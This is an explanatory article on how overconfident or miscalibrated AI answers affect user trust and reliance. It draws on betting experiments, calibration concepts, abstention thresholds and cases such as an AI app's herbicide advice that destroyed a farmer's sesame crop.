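# Overconfident AI answers, user trust, and the cost of false acceptances and false rejections

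## What confidence, trust, reliance and acceptance mean

AI systems sometimes give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning study how such answers affect the people who receive them, and when a system should not answer.

For more than a year, Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in China's Anhui province, had been asking an AI app when to spray and fertilise. He only half believed it at first, but the answers were good, and in time he followed them without question. On July 10, 2026, he asked about weeds and pests in his sesame. The app produced a complete plan for spraying two herbicides and two insecticides by drone, according to *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). One of the herbicides, fomesafen, is meant for soybean fields and kills sesame. By the next day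 the weeds and the seedlings were dying, the seedlings faster. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the area at 10 hectares and the loss at about 150,000 yuan. When Wu asked the same app what had gone wrong, its reply named fomesafen.

Small type at the top of the conversation warned that AI output might contain errors and needed checking, but Wu had never noticed it. He told the reporter that one sentence of caution in the answer itself would have saved the crop.

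One could draw two general conclusions from cases like this one. The first is that confident wrong answers lower users' trust in a system, so they rely on it less afterwards. The second is that letting a wrong answer through harms users more than holding back a right one, so designers should accept fewer answers to reduce mistakes. Both are plausible but hard to test without clearer definitions, because "trust" can mean a feeling or an act, and either the software or the user can let an answer through.

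### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

Confidence is the chance, stated by a system or implied by its wording, that its answer is right. A classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into categories, can attach a percentage to each output. A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, can express doubt in words. An unhedged instruction to spray a named product implies high confidence even without a number. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes confidence, which applies to a single task, from accuracy, which describes a system's record over many tasks.

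Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The experiment by Li and colleagues gives a convenient set of figures. Participants had to say which of three cities a photograph showed, with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Every group got the same accuracy. Only the average confidence differed:

- At an average of 70%, confidence matches accuracy and the system is calibrated.
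- At an average of 80%, the system is overconfident. Over 100 photographs its scores promise about 80 right answers and it delivers about 70.
- At an average of 60%, it is underconfident by the same ten points.

Calibration in the strict sense has to hold at each level of confidence, because average confidence can match overall accuracy even when a system is badly overconfident on the answers users are most likely to accept. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and another 50 at 50%, an average of 70%. If 45 of the first batch and 25 of the second are right, confidence matches accuracy at both levels, and a user can safely treat the two batches differently. If 35 in each batch are right, average confidence and overall accuracy are both still 70%, but the system is overconfident on the first batch and underconfident on the second.

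Overconfidence is a pattern over many answers, while a confident error is a single wrong answer given with high confidence. Either can occur without the other. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence will make about ten confident errors without being overconfident. A system that states 50% confidence and is right 30% of the time is overconfident, but none of its mistakes are confident errors. Wu's spraying plan was a confident error, but one answer is not enough to tell whether the app was overconfident, and his year of good advice might even be evidence that it was not.

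Some researchers use "miscalibrated" to describe single answers, although calibration is a property of many answers taken together. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) calls an answer "miscalibrated" when it is confident and wrong or unconfident and right. This label is convenient, but a system whose answers are "calibrated" in this sense can still be underconfident overall. In the paper's simulated system, the "calibrated" answers were right 70% of the time, while the ranges from which the researchers drew the confidence scores imply an average confidence of about 57%.

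### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's expectation that the system will be right. The human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See wrote the field's standard definition, which is somewhat wider: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, builds on that definition to separate trust from reliance. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales because an attitude is private, whereas reliance is behaviour that an observer can record directly.

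Reliance is whether the user acts on the answer. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the degree of reliance using weight of advice, the fraction of the distance a person moves from their own first estimate towards the system's. If someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, sees the system's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, they have moved half the distance, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

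Some measures of trust use behavior to infer what a person expects. Dhuliawala and colleagues had participants bet up to ten cents a question, reasoning that trust can't be measured directly and that what people report differs from what they do. A finding that "trust fell" may therefore rest on a questionnaire in one experiment and on money in another, and the two measures would not necessarily have moved together.

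Trust and reliance can each exist without the other. A person may fully expect a chatbot to get a sum right and still do it by hand for practice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about where they turn for help and found both cases. The students trusted teaching assistants, who know the subject and have taught it before, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI systems, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but used them anyway. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one of them explained. The interviews show that both cases occur, but eight students' accounts of their own behavior can't show how common they are. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, uses the phrase "reliance without trust" for cases where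 people use a system they don't trust.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a similar pattern in its far larger *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. When asked how far they trusted its output at work, 48% said they trusted it when they could easily verify the result, about 12% did not trust it for most tasks, and only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Most of the heavy users must therefore attach conditions to their trust. However, the survey measures use, which is broader than reliance. A programmer who asks for code, tests it and throws it away has used the system without relying on it.

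Researchers use "trust" and "reliance" differently. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) follows the philosopher Annette Baier in keeping "reliance" for inanimate things, such as a stool expected to bear one's weight. A stool that breaks does not betray anyone, because nobody credited it with intentions. The paper argues that people do credit AI systems with intentions, so "trust" is the better word for them. In research on alarms, "reliance" means what an operator does while the alarm stays silent. Most experiments on AI advice treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

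### Two decisions about every answer

Two decisions determine whether an answer gets used. The system makes the first, withholding the answer if its confidence is below a set level, called a threshold. Choosing to say "I don't know" instead of answering is called abstention. The user makes the second decision. In the scheme of Dhuliawala and colleagues, the user sees an answer together with the system's confidence and either accepts it or rejects it and looks for an answer elsewhere.

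Either decision can go wrong in two directions, which gives four outcomes at each stage.

| The answer is | The decision is | At the system's threshold | At the user's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | accept | The system shows a right answer | The user acts on a right answer |
| wrong | accept | False acceptance by the system: it shows a wrong answer | False acceptance by the user: they act on a wrong answer (misuse, or over-reliance) |
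| right | reject | False rejection by the system: it withholds a right answer | False rejection by the user: they turn down a right answer (disuse, or under-reliance) |
| wrong | reject | The system withholds a wrong answer | The user turns down a wrong answer |

Wu's loss required a false acceptance at both stages, first when the app showed the plan and then when he sprayed. The small-print warning was no substitute for abstention because it appeared above every answer, so he could not use it to work out which one to doubt. The app would have been correct to give no answer about fomesafen. It would have made a false rejection if it had given no answer on one of the many earlier occasions when its advice was good.

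*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, also illustrates the difference between the two stages. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to the airline's own page on the subject, which ruled out claims after travel. The wrong answer had got past the system, but Moffatt could have caught it by following the link. Instead, Moffatt relied on the reply and bought the tickets. The tribunal found that reasonable, saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded $650.88 in damages. In effect, it placed the duty of care on the operator of the first stage.

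A user's agreement with a system is weak evidence that they relied on it, because they might have given the same answer unaided. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accept right advice and refuse wrong advice, and 20 of them used a sequence of steps to address this problem. Li and colleagues' photograph task is typical: participants chose a city, saw the system's suggestion and its confidence, then chose again. Raees and Papangelis also warn against treating high reliance as a sign of good judgment. People who accept everything from a very accurate system will score well without showing that they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

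### A worked example with 100 questions

A system might get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Its developer can set a low confidence threshold, which withholds only the least confident answers, or a high one, which withholds more. At the system's stage, an answer is accepted if the system shows it. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that are accepted.

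| Threshold | Right, shown | Wrong, shown | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Low | 76 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 84% | 95% |
| High | 57 | 3 | 23 | 17 | 95% | 71% |

With the low threshold, the system shows 90 answers, of which 76 are right, so its precision is 84% (76/90). It has 80 right answers available, so its recall is 95% (76/80). With the high threshold, it shows 60 answers, of which 57 are right, so precision rises to 95% (57/60) and recall drops to 71% (57/80). Recall is out of 80 in both cases because the system has no right answer to the other 20 questions.

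A threshold can only withhold answers. Raising it from low to high withholds another 11 wrong answers and 19 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, which is the harm of one false acceptance divided by the harm of one false rejection. Precision and recall don't account for this ratio, but F-scores, which combine the two measures into one number, and scoring rules that deduct points for wrong answers each make an assumption about it.

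The user's decisions then change the figures again. Suppose that, with the low threshold, a user acts on 72 of the 76 right answers and 9 of the 14 wrong ones. Of the 81 answers acted on, 89% are right, compared with 84% of those shown, because the user caught five mistakes. But the user also rejected four right answers, and the system had already withheld another four, so the user acted on only 72 of the original 80, an end-to-end recall of 90%. A user who accepted everything would get the system's own figures and act on all 14 wrong answers. The same threshold can therefore produce quite different results for an expert and a beginner, and measuring only the answers shown does not establish how many wrong ones people acted on.

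A confidence threshold helps only to the extent that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the system picked its 60 answers at random, about 48 would be right, so recall would fall to 60% with no gain in precision, which would stay at 80%. Good separation does not require good calibration. Suppose an update inflates every confidence score by several points but leaves their order unchanged. A developer who notices can raise the threshold to match, and the system will show the same 60 answers. If nobody notices, answers that used to fall just short of the threshold will pass it, many of them wrong, and each will reach the user with an inflated score. Overconfidence can therefore cause false acceptances at both stages.

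## Betting experiments on trust after confident errors

A wrong answer that neither the system nor the user catches does harm immediately, and can do more later if the user starts to doubt correct answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured the later harm with a game in which people bet small sums on whether an AI system was right.

### How the game worked

Each participant saw 60 questions, each with the system's answer and a confidence score, in a session that lasted 6.7 minutes on average. For each question, the participant judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. Participants won the amount they bet if they judged correctly and lost it otherwise. In one example, the system names a painting supposedly found in a hidden vault in 2020, and the user bets eight cents that the answer is right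 and wins eight cents.

The painting is made up. The researchers first tried real trivia questions, but participants looked up the answers to win more money. So they had ChatGPT write questions that seem answerable but lack a key fact, each with two plausible answers, one of them arbitrarily marked "correct". Nobody could know the correct answer in advance, so the confidence score was the main clue. The AI system was also simulated, with a random procedure deciding whether each answer counted as right and how much confidence to attach to it.

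The three main groups differed only in items 11 to 15:

- The control group (39 people) saw ordinary items throughout. On these the system was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong.
- The second group (30 people) saw five confident errors, all with confidence between 70% and 100%.
- The third group (40 people) saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%.

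The ordinary items were "calibrated" only in the paper's loose sense, in that answers with a stated confidence above 55% were always right and those below 45% were always wrong. This makes the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers about 27 percentage points. (The paper gives the control group's gap as 0.29%, probably a slip for 0.29, or 29 points.) *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a later study with simulated assistants, used a stricter method. It drew a confidence between 50% and 95%, then made the answer right with exactly that probability.

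The looser method made the score very easy to use. A user who accepted every answer scored above 45% and rejected the rest could expect to judge 91% of ordinary items correctly. Many people learned something like this rule within ten items, but it then failed on five confident errors in a row.

### Bets, judgements and earnings

The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the group shown confident errors bet 5 cents, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The control group also judged 89% of answers correctly, compared with 78% for the other group (p = 0.03).

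One group might simply have contained bolder gamblers, so the researchers also compared users' bets before and after the errors. They used an interrupted time series, a model that fits a trend to the bets and looks for a sudden step in it. In simplified form:

bet on item *t* = β₀ + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × (1 if *t* is above 15, otherwise 0)

Here β₁ is the gradual change from item to item, and β₂ is the step after item 15. The full model also accounts for recent bets. The step was −1.4 cents for the group with five confident errors, so the drop does not depend on comparing different people.

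The evidence for a fall in correct judgements is weaker than the evidence for a fall in bets. When Dhuliawala and colleagues split the session, the same group judged 86% of answers correctly up to item 40 and 90% after it. Both figures are well above 78%, so the 78% seems to include the five confident errors. A user who misjudged all five and then got 88% of the remaining 45 items right would score 79%, close to the reported figure. If the 78% does include them, most of the gap between 89% and 78% comes from misjudging those five items, and users' ability to judge later answers suffered much less.

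After the intervention, the control group earned 5.2 cents per item and the group that saw confident errors earned 4.0 cents. Smaller bets explain most of the difference. After item 40, the control group bet 6.8 cents per item and judged 92% of answers correctly, while the other group bet 5.3 cents and judged 90% correctly. If bet size were unrelated to whether a judgement was correct, these figures would give earnings of about 5.7 and 4.2 cents. Had the second group also bet 6.8 cents, it would have earned about 5.4 cents, closing four-fifths of the gap between those two estimates.

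Both groups bet too little. Wins and losses were equal, so anyone more than 50% sure of a judgement would earn the most, on average, by betting the full ten cents. The confident errors made users bet even less, although their judgements at that point were almost as good as the control group's.

### From one error to nine

In a second experiment, the number of confident errors varied from one to nine. Earnings here are counted from item 19 onward, so the control group's figure differs slightly from the one above.

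| Confident errors | Users | Step in bets (cents) | Earnings per item (cents) | Bet up to item 40 (cents) | Correct up to item 40 | Bet after item 40 (cents) | Correct after item 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 5.3 | 6.6 | 92% | 6.8 | 92% |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 (not significant) | 4.8 | 6.2 | 87% | 6.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 84% | 5.9 | 82% |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 86% | 5.3 | 90% |
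| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 80% | 5.5 | 86% |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 72% | 5.8 | 84% |

The effect of a single confident error was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). This is weak evidence that one error is harmless, because this was the smallest group and the estimated effect, half a cent, is more than a third of the effect after five errors. The first error may well do more damage than each of the next four, but these data are not enough to establish that.

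Bets did not keep falling as the number of errors rose. The drop was largest after five errors and smaller after seven and nine, which Dhuliawala and colleagues describe as a plateau. Earnings kept falling, to 2.9 cents per item after nine errors, and in that group poor judgement reduced earnings more than small bets did. The trends were not smooth, however. Users earned more after three errors than after one, and late in the session the group with five errors judged better than the group with three. Each group had 27 to 39 people, so small differences between neighbouring groups mean little.

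The groups with five or more errors judged better after item 40 than before it, but their bets barely changed. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that five errors are enough to affect trust long-term. "Long-term" here means the 45 items after the errors, which took about five minutes, a short time to learn whether trust returns.

### From mathematics to trivia

Many AI systems answer questions on every subject through one interface, so losing trust in a system on one subject could affect users' trust in it on another. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing labeled mathematics and trivia questions and confining the confident errors to one type. The errors were in mathematics for 31 people and in trivia for another 31.

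Users distinguished between the two subjects, but not sharply. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject that had contained the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so a little over half of the effect carried over. Average bets ended up at 5.0 and 5.4 cents, respectively.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found a similar partial carry-over. Its 240 participants worked through three blocks of ten tasks with one simulated assistant, which was right on 30% of grammar checks, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants stated how likely the assistant was to be right next time, instead of betting on it. An estimate that was 10 points higher at the end of one block predicted an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next, although the tasks had little in common. The carry-over was about 4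 points in a simpler statistical model.

The same experiment is harder to square with the idea that a few errors destroy trust. Biswas and colleagues found that, within a block, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Their assistant gave no confidence scores. Perhaps errors change people's beliefs more when a high score has led them to expect a right answer, but neither study compared the two cases.

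### Wrong answers or overconfident ones

The five confident errors differed from ordinary items in that the answers were all wrong and the confidence scores were high. By item 15, a typical user in the group that saw them had seen 7 right answers, compared with 10 or 11 for a typical user in the control group. Even a user who ignored the scores would have had good reason to think less of the system. The study had no group that saw five wrong answers in a row at low confidence, so it can't separate the harm of being wrong from the harm of being overconfident.

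The existing groups provide some indirect evidence. About 18 of the control group's 60 answers were wrong, all with fairly low scores, but its bets still rose, so scattered low-confidence errors did no visible harm. The group with five underconfident right answers faced a similar run of lost bets if its members followed the scores, but its bets fell less, so consecutive losses cannot be the whole explanation either. A run of low-confidence errors might still have lowered bets by a cent or more.

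Earlier research is mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) calls the link between calibration and trust relatively under-explored. It describes a study in which confidence scores had little influence on trust, while a model's stated and observed accuracy had more. Based on that evidence, the wrong answers could account for most of the drop in trust.

Research on human witnesses supports the opposite view, and it compares confident errors with less confident ones, which the betting game does not. In two experiments, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) found that an error in testimony damaged witnesses more if they had been confident about it. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible than the confident one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident and found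 that the choice depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched their accuracy, not on either alone. People may not judge software as they judge witnesses, but the result makes it plausible that a high confidence score adds to the damage an error does to trust.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, came closer to an answer for AI systems by keeping the system's accuracy at 50% in every group and changing only its confidence scores. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the system said was more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so watching closely didn't help. Confidence centred on 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones in the standard group, and on 88% and 50% in the overconfident group.

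From these judgements, Li and Steyvers estimated baseline trust, meaning how likely a person thinks the system is to be right when it states 50% confidence. It started at about 65% and by the last trial had fallen to about 57% in the standard group and about 13% in the overconfident group. Overconfidence can thus lower trust even when the error rate stays the same.

The lower trust did not make participants' judgements less accurate. Over the last ten trials, the overconfident group was correct 87% of the time and the standard group 86%, although the overconfident group had started lower, at 55% compared with 62%. The overconfident group's distrust was justified because the answers it saw at 50% confidence were almost always wrong.

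Users in the betting game lost money by becoming wary because the old pattern returned after item 15, so what they had learned from the five errors no longer applied. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the overconfidence was constant, and users who learned to discount the scores kept benefiting. The errors also differed, since wrong answers in Li and Steyvers' overconfident group centred on 50% confidence and few reached 70%, the minimum for a confident error in the betting game. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to inflated scores in general. It remains unknown how much of the 1.4-cent step came from high confidence and how much from the answers simply being wrong.

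### What a bet measures

Participants bet on their own judgement of whether an answer was right, so someone certain that it was wrong had as much reason to bet ten cents as someone certain that it was right. A low bet therefore shows that the user was unsure, not that they expected the system to fail. A user who had decided that very high scores now meant wrong answers would distrust the system on those items but could still bet heavily.

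Bets do not measure reliance itself. The share of the system's answers that users accepted would measure it, but the main results are average bets, correct judgements and earnings. Users also could not stop consulting the system or look for an answer elsewhere.

Attitudes to risk also affect bets. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, asked 13 people to decide whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then to place a low or a high bet on that decision. The low bet was always 50p, and the high bet ranged from £1 to £10. As the high bet grew, people chose it less often after correct decisions, even though they were no worse at recognising words. In the model that fitted best, losses weighed on average 2.7 times as much as equal gains. With that weighting alone, a person would accept an even bet only if they were at least 73% sure of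 winning. Around that point, a modest loss of certainty could produce a large drop in bets.

Participants' betting habits also strongly influenced their bets in the ETH game. Dhuliawala and colleagues trained statistical models to predict each bet. A model given only the current confidence score was off by 2.9 cents on average. Adding the person's history reduced the error to 2.0 cents, and a neural network that processed the whole sequence reduced it to 1.8. The most useful single predictor was the person's previous average bet. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that trust builds on past interactions, but a stable taste for gambling would produce some of the same pattern.

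None of this overturns the main result. Random assignment should spread cautious gamblers across the groups, and the time-series analysis looks for a change in bets over the session. A general reaction to losing is not an obvious explanation either. *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’* reports experiments in which people bet more after losing streaks, while their confidence ratings did not rise. The confident errors very probably did make people less sure, but the bets cannot show by how much, because a two-cent drop in a bet does not correspond to any fixed fall in expectation.

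A different payment rule could measure participants' expectations directly. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* describes a method called matching probability, in which participants cannot lose money. A participant would choose the lottery for a prize that they found exactly as attractive as winning the same prize if the AI system was right. If they chose a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, they thought the AI system had a 70% chance of being right.

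### The cost of underconfident right answers

The group that saw five right answers at low confidence earned 4.2 cents per item afterwards, 1.0 cents less than the control group's 5.2. The group that saw confident errors earned 4.0 cents, or 1.2 cents less than the control group. Bets fell further after confident errors, which Dhuliawala and colleagues emphasise were worse, but the two groups' earnings differed by only 0.2 cents per item, or about nine cents over the remaining 45 items. With groups of 30 and 40 people, that difference is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

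Users also learn from low scores on right answers that the score is a poor guide, and this continues to hurt their decisions after the scores return to normal. The study is therefore weak evidence that designers should worry mainly about confident errors. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) also found immediate harm from both overconfidence and underconfidence. Participants tended to accept confident recommendations even when these were wrong, and miscalibrated low confidence led them to reject accurate ones.

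Under the game's rules, believing a wrong answer and disbelieving a right one each lost exactly the sum bet. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a system that detects cancer, where an unnecessary check by a doctor does less harm than a misdiagnosis. Their earnings figures show how each kind of miscalibration affects later judgements and bets when both mistakes lose the same amount. They don't measure how the harms of the two mistakes compare in any real use.

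### Outside the game

The researchers list further limits. Participants knew they were being observed and played for money, whereas most people consult an AI system to learn something. Real questions do not come with labels such as "trivia" and "mathematics". People also tend to use a search engine in bursts, and the gaps between bursts might weaken trust or distrust that builds up quickly over 60 consecutive items. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that uncalibrated advice helped users. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the experiment did not track the effect of miscalibration over time.

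A run of five confident errors is rare if errors are independent. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports that one AI agent answering multiple-choice mathematics questions was overconfident overall, with a mean confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 73%. When it stated 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time. At that rate, five such answers in a row would all be wrong about once in 25,000 runs. Real errors cluster, because someone may ask several questions about a subject the system handles badly. Even so, the single-error group, for which the effect was not significant, is probably closer to most people's experience than the five-error group.

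Players in the betting game learned the correct answer within seconds of every bet. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that such feedback greatly affects trust. In four experiments, participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser, usually a language model, and then answered again. Some of the models always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful models 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Wu learned within a day that the spraying plan was bad because his seedlings were dying. Many wrong answers have no such visible result, and the betting experiment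 doesn't show how those answers affect trust.

Survey answers suggest that reactions vary widely in ordinary use. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of the language model users surveyed said that encounters with invented facts had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known that language models invent facts, and probably lost their trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example.

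## Whether trust returns and whether people use the system less

The ETH betting game ended about five minutes after the last confident error, with bets still low. Some research on older automation found a quicker recovery. John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a process with an automatic pump and tracked their trust in it from trial to trial. According to Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, trust fell after a failure and recovered promptly once the pump worked properly. A failure after a period of reliable operation lowered trust significantly, while one that followed other failures had little effect. When the pump failed on every trial, trust began to rise, probably because people got used to a faulty machine. Bets in the ETH game also stopped falling after five errors.

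### First errors and latest errors

If a failure damages trust most when it follows a good record, the first failure should do more damage than any later one. Wickens and Xu called this the first failure effect. The rival idea, recency, is that people give the most weight to whatever happened last.

Sanchez tested both questions with a simulated farm vehicle. Sixty people aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75 steered the vehicle for an hour while an automated system warned them of deer in their path. The hour contained 240 events of 15 seconds each, and the system was wrong on 11 of them, so it was right about 95% of the time. The errors came in the first half hour for a third of the participants, in the second half hour for another third, and throughout the hour for the rest. Drivers could check the system by pressing the space bar to look out of the window, but the steering keys stopped working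 while they looked.

At the end, the people with late errors reported less trust than either of the other groups. Sanchez attributes this to recency, but the time since the last error can't fully explain it, because the group whose errors were spread out also had its last error at minute 58 and still reported more trust. All of the late-error group's errors came in the last half hour, after 30 minutes without any. Either the density of recent errors or disappointment after a perfect start could have lowered its ratings.

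Sanchez compared how many people checked the window just before and just after each error. Checking jumped notably after the first error only in that same group, where the system had performed perfectly for half an hour. In the other two groups, many people were already checking in the first minute, so expectations were low when an early error came. This agrees with Lee and Moray's result. A first failure seems to reduce trust because of the good record before it, and a late failure can reduce trust for the same reason.

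Studies of robots disagree about when errors reduce trust most. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust most and another in which severe errors at the beginning did. In the paper's own experiment, 364 participants each saw a simulated classifier label 14 images. They played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The classifier made either no mistakes or one, which was always to flag something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point.

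Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, and was 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military role, trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe final error than after no error.

The evidence that timing matters is weaker. Averaged over both roles and both levels of severity, trust was 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after an error on the last. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the effect of timing was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.047). None of the significant differences they list between pairs of groups is between a severe first error and an equally severe last one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a severe late error damages trust than that it does more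 damage than a severe early one.

Freel and colleagues also conclude that people forgave late errors more readily in the social media role, where no difference between groups was significant. But trust in that role was 0.55 points lower after a severe final error than after none. With about 23 people in each group, a drop of that size could easily fail to reach significance, so the two roles may not differ much.

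### What repairs trust

A run of good performance is the best-supported way to restore trust. It restored trust in Lee and Moray's pump and may have done the same for Sanchez's early-error group. That group rated its trust only once, at the end, so the rating can't show whether participants lost trust and regained it or never lost much. Some of Freel and colleagues' participants described a recovery. One moderator thought the classifier was bad when it got the first image wrong and "surprisingly really good" by the end. Participants in the military role were less forgiving of a severe first error. One wrote that 13 correct answers afterwards meant nothing, because the classifier had shown that it could make substantial mistakes.

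Explanations seem to work less well after serious harm. Freel and colleagues cite research on a social robot where attempts to repair trust, including explanations, became largely ineffective once an error had high-stakes consequences. Neither the experiment by Freel and colleagues nor Sanchez's tested an apology. An apology gives users no evidence about whether the next answer will be right, so any lasting effect would probably depend on the answers that follow.

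Restoring trust is not always good for the user. If the system is no more accurate than before, higher trust may only lead people to accept more of its mistakes. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit recency by arranging outputs so that a session ends well, which would raise trust without improving the answers. The sessions in these experiments were short, about 14 minutes for the classifier and an hour for the farm vehicle, so they don't show what happens over weeks of ordinary use.

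### Algorithm aversion

You can't tell from trust ratings alone whether people will stop using a system. In Sanchez's simulator, older drivers reported more trust than younger ones but checked the alarms more often. Even those whose warning system made no errors in the last half hour kept checking its alarms.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied choices directly in *Algorithm Aversion*, their name for people's tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. In the basic version of the experiment, participants played business school admissions officers. They saw facts about real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each student's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

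In the first stage of the experiment, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. In the second stage, everyone chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts for ten more students or on the model's, with a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

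In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. They gave up money by avoiding it. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, while the participants' own earned $1.38. In two other studies, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. The model had a much larger advantage in these, with about half the human error, but people who had seen its forecasts were still less likely to choose it. Across all five studies, the model did better than 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts. Even those 610 were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

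The model for business students missed by 23 percentiles on average, so people who saw its forecasts and had expected better were right to lose some confidence in it. Their mistake was to choose a human forecaster who missed by 27. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.5 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Those who saw both sets of forecasts ended up about equally confident in the model and in themselves, and most people who were equally confident chose the human. A modest loss of trust was enough to change the decision because people no longer had more confidence in the model than in themselves.

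People can also use a system less when their trust in it has not changed. In one study, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others were paid under much stricter rules. Those with the easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.2 compared with 2.7). Similarly, Lee and Moray had found that most people left the pump on automatic when they trusted it more than their own manual control.

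*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up by the same team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The team's 2015 experiments had offered an all-or-nothing choice, whereas chatbot users can edit or ignore answers one at a time. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) described earlier evidence as mixed and concluded that people generally prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This is compatible with the earlier finding of aversion if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see them err. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human.

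People reacted much less strongly to errors in a recent experiment with generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

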